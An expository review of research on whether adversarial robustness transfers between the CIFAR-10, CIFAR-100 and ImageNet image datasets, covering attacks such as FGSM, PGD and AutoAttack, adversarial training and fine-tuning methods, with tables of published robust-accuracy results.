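# Transfer of adversarial robustness between image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

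## Attacks, datasets and ways of fine-tuning

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers are neural networks. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, make these networks give the wrong label. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained an ordinary network that classified 96.0% of its test images correctly, but 0.0% once they attacked the images with such changes. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the right label despite these attacks. Training a network to be robust takes far more computing than ordinary training and seems to need more images too.

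Transfer learning is the usual way to deal with a shortage of training resources. It adapts a source model, already trained on a source dataset, to a different target dataset, using a fraction of the computation needed to train from scratch. This is routine when only accuracy matters, but it is less clear whether robustness also transfers. Some researchers find that a robust model's features transfer well enough that a new final layer is nearly all the model needs. Others find that most of the robustness has to be trained in again, and a third view is that the outcome depends on how stable the features are on the new images. The experiments mostly transfer models between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three standard image collections, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how the attacks work and which parts of the model changed.

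### Attacks

Write an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be its true label. An adversarial example is a second image $x+\delta$ that the model gets wrong, where no entry of $\delta$ is larger than a perturbation budget ε:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The changed image must also stay a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Many papers write this as ε = 8. The usual budgets are 4/255 and 8/255, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025).

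Random changes of this size do almost nothing. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that random noise must be very strong to fool a typical network. Attacks work with much smaller changes because they choose the direction of the change for each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who pushes each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the sum moves by about $96m$. That is as much as if 96 inputs had each moved across their entire range, although no single input has changed visibly.

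The same paper justified the per-pixel limit by arguing that a sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than the file format can store. Strictly, that argument covers only limits below 1/255. The larger limits now in use rely on the looser idea that a person would still see the same object.

From this account Goodfellow and colleagues derived a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights $\theta$ gets further from the right answer on image $x$. Then

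$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss, then moves all the values at once in those directions by the full budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, stresses that this method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack.

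Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each value to the nearest one that is within ε of the original image and inside the valid range. With ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, taking seven in training and twenty in their hardest test. Without the projection, seven steps could change a value by as much as 14/255, which exceeds ε.

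A robust accuracy means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. Their robust CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but with a budget of 8/255 its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

The evidence for trusting PGD came from restarting it 100,000 times around single images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss. This conjecture turned out to be too optimistic for some models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to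 the true label. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the model's raw scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of the model's decisions or making it more robust.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
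- the same method with a loss in which the scale of the scores cancels out, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches by random trial.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models, and 13 of them had robust accuracy more than ten points below the original claim. One CIFAR-10 model scored 79.67% against the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% against the full set. The drop is smaller for models with plain adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model that Hendrycks and colleagues had transferred from a downsampled ImageNet went from 57.4% to 54.92%, and their CIFAR-100 model from 33.5% to 28.42%. PGD figures for this kind of model are therefore usually a few points too high, which matters more when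 the models being compared differ by three points than when they differ by twenty. AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to rank more than 120 defended models at the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done his worst:

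$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. In practice, for each small batch of images, one runs a few steps of PGD on each image against the current model, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their true labels. The attacks have to be recomputed for every batch because each update changes the model.

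The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so updating them on the attacked images might not lower the quantity in the formula. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, implies that these updates do lower it when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

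The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, and cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learn to handle only those images and have no resistance to PGD. Nearly all later work therefore trains on PGD images.

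Adversarial training with PGD has three drawbacks that explain the interest in transfer. First, it is slow, because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Hendrycks and colleagues put the total at ten times ordinary training time or more. Second, it lowers clean accuracy, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Third, the resulting robustness generalizes poorly to new images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large CIFAR-10 networks reach 100% robust accuracy on training images but only 45.8% on test images, which suggests that 50,000 training images are too few. A larger source dataset might make up for the shortage.

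### The datasets

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (1,000-class version) | varies; models usually take 224×224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 32×32 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

All four hold colour photographs of everyday things. The two CIFAR sets are the same size, but CIFAR-100 spreads its images over ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 training images for each class where CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Downsampled ImageNet is ImageNet with every picture shrunk to CIFAR size. (The 50,000 ImageNet test images are officially a validation set, which researchers use for testing.)

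A model trained on images of one size generally works badly on images of another, so transfer between ImageNet and CIFAR requires resizing the images in one of the datasets. The choice of which to resize affects both convenience and results. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) enlarged the CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 and fed them to an ordinary ImageNet model. This spreads each original pixel over roughly a 7×7 patch and makes the image blurry. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained on Downsampled ImageNet, a version with smaller images, so their model could take CIFAR images without resizing.

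### The choices in a transfer

Researchers choose whether to train the source model on clean or attacked images, whether to fine-tune it on clean or attacked images from the target dataset, and how much of the network to update during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean images is called standard fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on attacked images is called adversarial fine-tuning. The combinations differ in where any final robustness could have come from.

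| Training on the source | Fine-tuning on the target | Where robustness could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Nowhere; this is the baseline, usually at or near 0% |
| Standard | Adversarial | The target stage only |
| Adversarial | Standard | The source model only |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Both |

The lightest way to fine-tune is linear probing, which freezes the feature extractor (all layers before the last) and trains only a new final layer that turns the features into target labels. The new layer is needed because the source and target have different classes. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, describes each image by 2,048 features, so a final layer for CIFAR-100 has about 205,000 weights to train, out of more than 20 million in the network. Training so few weights limits how well the model can fit the target data. When Shafahi and colleagues applied linear probing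 to a robust ImageNet model, the new layer could fit only 88.84% of the clean images it trained on.

Full fine-tuning starts from the source weights and updates every layer. It usually gives better clean accuracy, but it can overwrite whatever made the source model robust.

Some methods retrain more than the last layer but less than the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues divided a network into 17 blocks and retrained the last one, then the last two, and so on. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probing and full fine-tuning with four methods that train a small set of weights spread through the network. Adapters are small new modules in every layer. LoRA keeps the large weight matrices fixed and learns a compact correction to some of them. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and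 prompt tuning feeds extra learned inputs into each layer. All four also train a new final layer.

For adversarial fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues write the weights in two groups, the frozen $\theta$ and the tunable $\hat\theta$:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\ \theta\cup\hat\theta)\Big].$$

In adversarial linear probing, the attack targets the entire network, but training updates only the final layer's parameters, $\hat\theta$. An attacker can therefore exploit any weakness in the feature extractor, and only the final layer can be adjusted to compensate.

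Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested all twelve combinations of source training (clean, adversarial or none), fine-tuning (clean or adversarial) and source layers (frozen or retrained). Their source models learned from unlabelled images, so their results are not directly comparable with those from labelled ImageNet.

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal using running averages of the data that passes through. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze the weights of their feature extractors but let these averages adjust to the target images, so the "frozen" extractors changed a little even in linear probing.

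The grid can also be used to split a final score into inherited and newly trained robustness. Hua and colleagues fine-tune the same robust source model twice, once on clean target images and once on attacked ones. They count the robust accuracy after the clean run as inherited, and the extra robust accuracy after the attacked run as newly trained. The split is rough because adversarial fine-tuning may rebuild robustness that the source already supplied, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't separate the two.

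### Retained robustness

Retained robustness is a model's robust accuracy after transfer, measured against a stated reference. Two common references are the source model's robust accuracy on the source dataset and the robust accuracy of a model trained adversarially on the target dataset from the start.

A transferred model can look robust compared with its source model and much less robust compared with a model adversarially trained on the target dataset. Shafahi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting model had 22.66% accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 5/255. The source model had about 27% on ImageNet under the same attack, so the transferred model kept 84% of that accuracy, and Shafahi and colleagues conclude that it keeps most of the robustness. But the same kind of network adversarially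 trained on CIFAR-10 had 53.11% accuracy, and the transferred model reached only 43% of that.

Both percentages are correct, but using the source as the reference sets a low bar, because ImageNet is a much harder task. It requires picking the right label out of 1,000 under attack, whereas a model that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. The transferred model also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. The source model classified 59.05% of clean ImageNet images correctly and kept a little under half of those under attack, while the transferred model classified 88.33% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and kept about a quarter.

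On CIFAR-100, the transferred model scored 15.21%, which is 56% of the source model's score on ImageNet and 51% of the 29.54% from adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The two percentages are close because CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, is hard enough that a model trained directly on it does not score much higher than the source model did on ImageNet.

Comparing robustness on the target dataset with robustness on the source is the natural way to test whether features still resist attacks when the images change, though differences in difficulty between the datasets make the result harder to interpret. Only a comparison with a model adversarially trained on the target helps someone decide whether to skip that training.

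### Two questions that sound similar

In the literature on attacks, "transfer" often means that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Such examples often work, though they tend to do less harm than attacks computed directly on the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that examples made for an ordinary digit classifier caused an error rate of 19.6% in an adversarially trained one, and examples made for the robust classifier caused an error rate of 40.9% in the ordinary one. The robust CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% under seven steps of PGD computed on the model itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training. None of these experiments adapted a model to a new dataset.

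Salman and colleagues found that robust source models often give better clean accuracy after transfer. Over twelve target datasets, robust ImageNet models matched or beat standard ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. With linear probing on CIFAR-10, the best robust model reached 95.50% and the best standard one 81.29%; with full fine-tuning, they reached 98.70% and 97.72%. Shafahi and colleagues had found the reverse with linear probing, with 88.33% from the robust source and 90.49% from the standard one. Both groups tested a ResNet-50, and their results differ mostly in the standard model's accuracy, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group trained the last layer. These are all accuracies on clean images, and a model can gain clean accuracy while losing all its resistance to attack.

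## The case for reusing robust features without adversarial training on the target

If linear probing preserved robustness along with accuracy, a model would need adversarial training only once, on a large source dataset. Anyone could then adapt it to any number of target datasets by training a new final layer on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues argue that this largely works because a robust network's robustness comes from its feature extractor, and so remains when the final layer is replaced and trained without attacked images.

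One inequality captures the reasoning. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features that the extractor computes for an image $x$, and let the final layer give label $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i$. Suppose that no attack within the budget can move the features of $x$ by more than a distance $s$. An attack can then change the gap between the score of the true label $y$ and that of a wrong label $i$ by at most $\|w_y-w_i\|\,s$, so the model keeps the right answer whenever

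$$(w_y-w_i)\cdot h(x)+b_y-b_i \;>\; \|w_y-w_i\|\,s \quad\text{for every } i\neq y.$$

The argument holds whether the weights $w$ were learned from clean or attacked images. Ordinary training on clean images already increases the left side, and a robust extractor keeps $s$ small. Theoretical work on large pretrained models is consistent with this. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) links a classifier's robustness to an adversarial contrastive loss, which is small when attacks barely change a model's features.

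The inequality also shows two ways transfer can fail. Adversarial training made $s$ small on source images, but $s$ could be much larger on target images. Even if $s$ stays small, the features could place the target classes so close together that a small shift moves an image across a boundary.

### Retraining the last blocks on clean images

Shafahi and colleagues first tested which part of a robust network needs adversarial training, keeping each network on its original dataset. They used the robust CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues and trained a second network on CIFAR-100 with the same recipe. In each network, they reset a growing number of blocks to random weights, starting from the end and working back through all 17. They retrained the reset blocks on clean images for 20,000 steps, with all earlier layers frozen, and measured robust accuracy after each run under PGD-20 with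 a budget of 8/255.

Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network had 45.84% robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues got 46.06% after retraining the last block and 46.43% after retraining the last two. On CIFAR-100, the same steps raised robust accuracy from 22.76% to 24.61% and 24.72%, respectively. When they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy dropped suddenly, to about 2% and then zero on CIFAR-10, and to about 1% and then nearly zero on CIFAR-100.

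The small gains on CIFAR-10 mean little, since a test on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. More importantly, retraining the end of the network on clean images did no harm, so the final layer does not have to learn from attacked images.

It is less clear how many blocks can be retrained without losing robustness. The last block is the final layer, and the one before it holds only batch normalisation and pooling, so the scores of 46.06% and 46.43% involve almost no retraining of the features. Robustness falls sharply when earlier blocks are retrained too, which fits the view that it depends on the feature extractor, but also shows that the earliest blocks can't preserve it alone. When enough of the later blocks are retrained on clean images, they presumably learn fragile patterns that the robust version had learned to avoid.

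The same pattern appears in much smaller networks. Wünsch's bachelor's thesis at Leiden, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2026), describes earlier work by Baumann on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Baumann also retrained a robust network layer by layer, starting from the last layer, and found a "drop point" beyond which robustness fell drastically. When he adapted the network to EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, retraining exactly up to that point gave the best compromise between accuracy and robustness.

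The drop point is a problem for anyone who wants good accuracy on the target. *CARTL*, a paper on robust transfer, criticises the advice to retrain only the last layer as too narrow, because many real transfers require adapting several layers. In its experiments, accuracy rises with the number of fine-tuned layers, and that number also strongly affects how much robustness transfers.

### From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10

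Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether robustness transfers to new images, since retraining on the same dataset can't show this. They froze the feature extractor of the robust CIFAR-100 network and trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. They repeated this with an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, and later with two ImageNet networks and enlarged CIFAR images. Their scores, shown below, are percentages of test images. CW-20 is a 20-step attack with a different loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed.

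| Target and budget | How the model was made | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary CIFAR-100 source, new final layer | 83.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Robust CIFAR-100 source, new final layer | 72.05 | 17.70 | 17.43 |
| | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | Ordinary ImageNet source, new final layer | 90.49 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
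| | Robust ImageNet source, new final layer | 88.33 | 22.66 | 26.01 |
| | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 82.00 | 53.11 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 5/255 | Ordinary ImageNet source, new final layer | 72.84 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| | Robust ImageNet source, new final layer | 68.88 | 15.21 | 18.34 |
| | Adversarial training on CIFAR-100 | 59.90 | 29.54 | – |

The best evidence that robust features can be reused without adversarial training on the target is a comparison between an ordinary and a robust CIFAR-100 network. Each got the same kind of new layer, trained on the same clean CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network had 0.00% robust accuracy and the robust one had 17.70%. Neither was trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the difference must come from the source model.

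Whether the transferred network's 17.70% robust accuracy is a good result depends on the baseline. It is 78% of the source network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (22.76%), and the transfer required training only one layer, on clean images. But it is only 39% of the 45.84% achieved by the network that Mądry and colleagues trained directly on CIFAR-10.

The 78% is the higher figure but also the more misleading one, because CIFAR-10 is easier than CIFAR-100. Always giving the same answer scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The transferred model beats its baseline on CIFAR-10 by only 7.7 points, while the source network beats its baseline on CIFAR-100 by 21.8 points. Measured from these baselines, the transfer kept about 35% of the source's robustness and about 21% of what direct training achieves.

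The case looks even weaker on clean accuracy. The transferred model classified 72.05% of clean images correctly, 11 points below the model transferred from the ordinary source and 15 points below the one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For this pair of datasets, direct adversarial training did better on both measures, and the only reason to prefer transfer would be that it takes little compute.

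Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the target model is robust, "although less so than the source", and that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. To recover accuracy on clean images, they also tried updating the whole network while penalising any change in its features.

### From ImageNet to the CIFAR datasets

ImageNet is a more realistic source, and the trade-off looks better with it. The adversarially trained comparison models in the table use the same architecture and enlarged images as the transferred models, so the differences aren't due to network size or image resolution.

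On CIFAR-10 the transferred model was 6 points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one, and on CIFAR-100 it was 9 points more accurate. In exchange it gave up 30 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. This is a real choice between two kinds of model, where the transfer from CIFAR-100 had offered only a worse one. (The scores at 5/255 are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the smaller budget makes the attack weaker and the networks differ too.)

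Under attack, the three transferred models in the table keep 22% to 26% of their correct answers, while the three models adversarially trained on the target keep 49% to 65%. This difference would matter to a user who expects attacks.

Training a new layer on clean images is much faster, however. Adversarial fine-tuning with three PGD steps took Shafahi and colleagues about three times as long, and training only the new layer also gave better results when few target images per class were available. Wünsch tested the clean-retraining approach from MNIST to EMNIST and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, using nine network architectures in all, and found it 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch. These figures exclude the time needed to train the robust source model, which is most worthwhile if several targets share the model.

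Wünsch also reports that the transfers retained about 66% of the robustness, but this figure measures something different from the 39% above. He used PGD to search for the smallest budget that fools the model on each image, then took the median over all images. Suppose that median is 8/255 for one model and 66% of that, about 5.3/255, for another. At a budget of 8/255, the first model still gets half of the images right. The second gets fewer than half right, but the median doesn't determine how many fewer, so a model could keep two thirds of its median and still lose most of its robust accuracy at the usual budget.

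### When the source features fit the target

If reuse works because the features suit the new images, clean accuracy should give some indication of how much robustness transfers. Across several target datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between clean accuracy after linear probing on clean images and robust accuracy after linear probing on attacked images. Linear probing on attacked images was the most robust of all their methods on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, but far less robust than the others on CIFAR-10.

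They also concluded that most of the robustness after adversarial linear probing comes from the source model, which supports reusing robust features even when the new layer is trained on adversarial examples. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a model's accuracy under attack can't exceed its accuracy on clean images. Still, it is useful in practice, because one can train a final layer on clean target images and see how well the features fit before running any attacks.

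In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) object that robust features carry over to new domains only if the source dataset is large and diverse. Their experiments concern corruptions such as noise and blur, which are not chosen to fool the model, and their scores average over clean and corrupted images. They took a ResNet-18 that had learned to withstand corruptions on CIFAR-10 and gave it a new final layer for CIFAR-100. It scored 16.93%, against 52.03% for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the source and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the target, the same method scored 20.95%, against 20.56% for ordinary training on the target.

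The transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 probably failed because the model couldn't classify even unperturbed images well. Features that distinguish ten classes may not be enough to distinguish a hundred. This seriously limits the case for reusing robust features, but doesn't contradict it when the source is ImageNet. It suggests that a robust CIFAR-10 model, the easiest kind to train, is a poor choice for reuse.

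### Extra layers and a false gain in robustness

A single new layer on frozen ImageNet features could not fit all the clean CIFAR-100 training images, so Shafahi and colleagues tried a bigger head (the layers on top of the frozen extractor). They added one or more hidden layers of 2,048 units each and trained them on clean images.

This is a harder test of the view than linear probing. A linear layer can amplify a shift in the features by at most a fixed factor, as in the inequality above. Several successive layers can each amplify the shift, and clean training does not discourage this.

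One hidden layer was enough to reach 100% accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on new images didn't improve, and more layers sometimes made it slightly worse. Dropout and batch normalisation, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, helped a little. Surprisingly, robust accuracy under PGD-20 increased with the number of layers.

Measured robustness rose with the number of hidden layers in the head even for the ordinary ImageNet source, which had no robustness to pass on. Shafahi and colleagues measured essentially 0% with no hidden layers, 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.31% with one, two and three, and 6.61% with five. Adding layers should not have this effect, because if an attacker can push the features of a cat picture to where the features of dog pictures usually lie, no head can tell the two apart, however many layers it has.

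They suspected the attack, since PGD with the cross-entropy loss can stall on a model that is very certain of its answers. Croce and Hein write out the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to that label. Near-certainty about the true label makes both $p_y-1$ and every other $p_i$ tiny.

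PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but rounding can. With 32-bit numbers, a lead of 20 for the true label's score is enough to round $p_y$ to exactly 1. The first term then disappears, and the attack no longer pushes the true label's score down. With a lead of a little over 100, the other probabilities round to zero as well. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point for all twenty steps and the image remains correctly classified.

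Heads with many layers are prone to this. Once a head classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making all its scores larger, and a deep head has many weights that can increase them. Croce and Hein showed the effect of large scores on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD failed until they divided the model's scores by a constant.

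The CW attack avoids the problem by leaving out the probabilities. Its loss is

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y ,$$

the score of the strongest wrong label minus that of the true one. Its gradient is the difference between two score gradients, and it doesn't fade as the model grows more certain. Under CW-20 the robust accuracy of the model from the ordinary source fell to 0.00%. The model from the robust source kept its robustness, even as the number of hidden layers increased.

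False gains of this kind were common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Vanishing gradients were one of three causes, along with broken and random gradients.

The 0.00% under CW proves that the model from the ordinary source is not robust, but the other CW result is weaker evidence of robustness, because a different attack might succeed where CW failed. Croce and Hein point out that extreme scores can hide the gradient of the CW loss too, and on some models they found it up to 21% worse than their own loss, which ignores the scale of the scores. For the robust ImageNet models with a single new layer, CW-20 was the weaker of the two attacks, leaving 26.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10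 compared with 22.66% under the other. Shafahi and colleagues' finding that extra layers do no harm is plausible, but they tested it before AutoAttack existed, using attacks that later work has improved on.

### Robust features as a filter

To investigate why features that resist attacks on ImageNet should also resist them on CIFAR, Shafahi and colleagues visualized the gradients that PGD follows. Earlier research had found that these gradients resemble objects in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones. For example, if an attack pushes an image towards "dog", the gradient of an adversarially trained network looks somewhat like a dog.

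The transferred CIFAR-100 models behaved like their sources. With a robust ImageNet source, the gradients resembled the class the attack pushed the image towards, although the extractor had never trained on CIFAR-100. Adding one or two hidden layers made no visible difference. With an ordinary source, the gradients did not resemble that class. From this, Shafahi and colleagues "speculate" that a robust feature extractor filters out the irrelevant parts of an image and passes on what is needed to recognise the object.

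The idea accounts for several of the results. If the filter has already removed the fragile patterns, a head trained on clean images can't learn to depend on them, however many layers it has. It would also explain the drop in clean accuracy, since some fragile patterns help classify clean images and the filter removes those too.

The gradient pictures are weak evidence. They show only a few images, judged by eye, with no measure of how closely a gradient resembles an object. They also come from models that are far from robust. The CIFAR-100 model with sensible-looking gradients still gets about 85% of attacked images wrong, so such gradients don't show that the features are stable enough to rely on. Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on the labels and images. Adversarial training on ImageNet trains a network to ignore features that are fragile and dispensable in ImageNet, but the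 gradient pictures don't show that the same features are fragile and dispensable in CIFAR.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved that a filter of this kind transfers in a simplified version of the networks behind language models. The network trains on many small tasks, each with two classes of points. For a new task, it receives $N$ clean labelled examples and must classify a further point that an attacker has moved. It adapts by in-context learning, reading the examples as part of its input without changing any weights, whereas even linear probing trains a final layer.

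If the network had adversarial training on the earlier tasks and has enough layers, its error on the new task approaches the lowest error any classifier could reach under attack, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With standard training, the network's error stays above that minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples.

The formula for the best classifier shows why clean examples are enough. In every task the points have the same average $\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$ (how much they vary, and in which directions), except that each task rotates them by a different random rotation. Before that rotation, the best weights without an attacker are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With an attacker they are

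$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\tau$ is a number that depends on the attacker's budget, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but not on the rotation.

Suppose two independent features are equally informative, one with mean 1 and variance 1, and a fainter one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier gives the faint feature ten times the weight. An attacker who can move the point by a distance of about 0.51 makes $\tau$ equal to 1, and the best weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The classifier now relies mostly on the strong feature, because a small push can reverse the faint one. This discount on faint features is the same in every task, so adversarial training can teach it once. Only the rotation is new in the target task, and it can be learned from clean examples.

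Kumano also found drawbacks that resemble those in the image experiments. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction. The guarantee holds because all tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so a feature that is faint in one task has an equally faint counterpart in the next. This correspondence is not guaranteed when the source is ImageNet and the target is a set of 32×32 photographs enlarged sevenfold.

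## The case for adversarial training on the target dataset

When Shafahi and colleagues reused robust features without attacking any target images, their models reached only about 40% to 50% of the robust accuracy of direct adversarial training. Proponents of the second view take this shortfall as a sign that a robust source model is a good starting point, but that high robustness on the target dataset also requires adversarial fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, treat it as established by recent work that fine-tuning on clean images preserves some robustness but not a high level of it.

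### Five epochs on attacked images

The main early result comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who adversarially trained a Wide ResNet (28 layers deep and ten times the usual width) on Downsampled ImageNet, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, updating every layer. This second stage lasted five epochs, or passes through the training images, at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas their recipe for training from scratch uses 100 epochs and starts at a learning rate of 0.1. The training attacks took ten PGD steps. The scores below are percentages of test images, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

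| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Robust source, adversarial linear probing | – | 46.6 | – | 26.1 |
| Robust source, full adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Starting from the robust source raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100, and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the source on untargeted attacks, which push an image towards any wrong label. Sources trained without attacks, or on targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen label, did not give substantial robustness.

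The gain persisted under stronger attacks. With 100 PGD steps instead of 20, the CIFAR-10 score fell only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 restarts per image on a sample of 1,000 test images, which lowered the score to 52.9%. That is still 7.1 points above the score of the network trained from scratch, which was tested only against the weaker attack.

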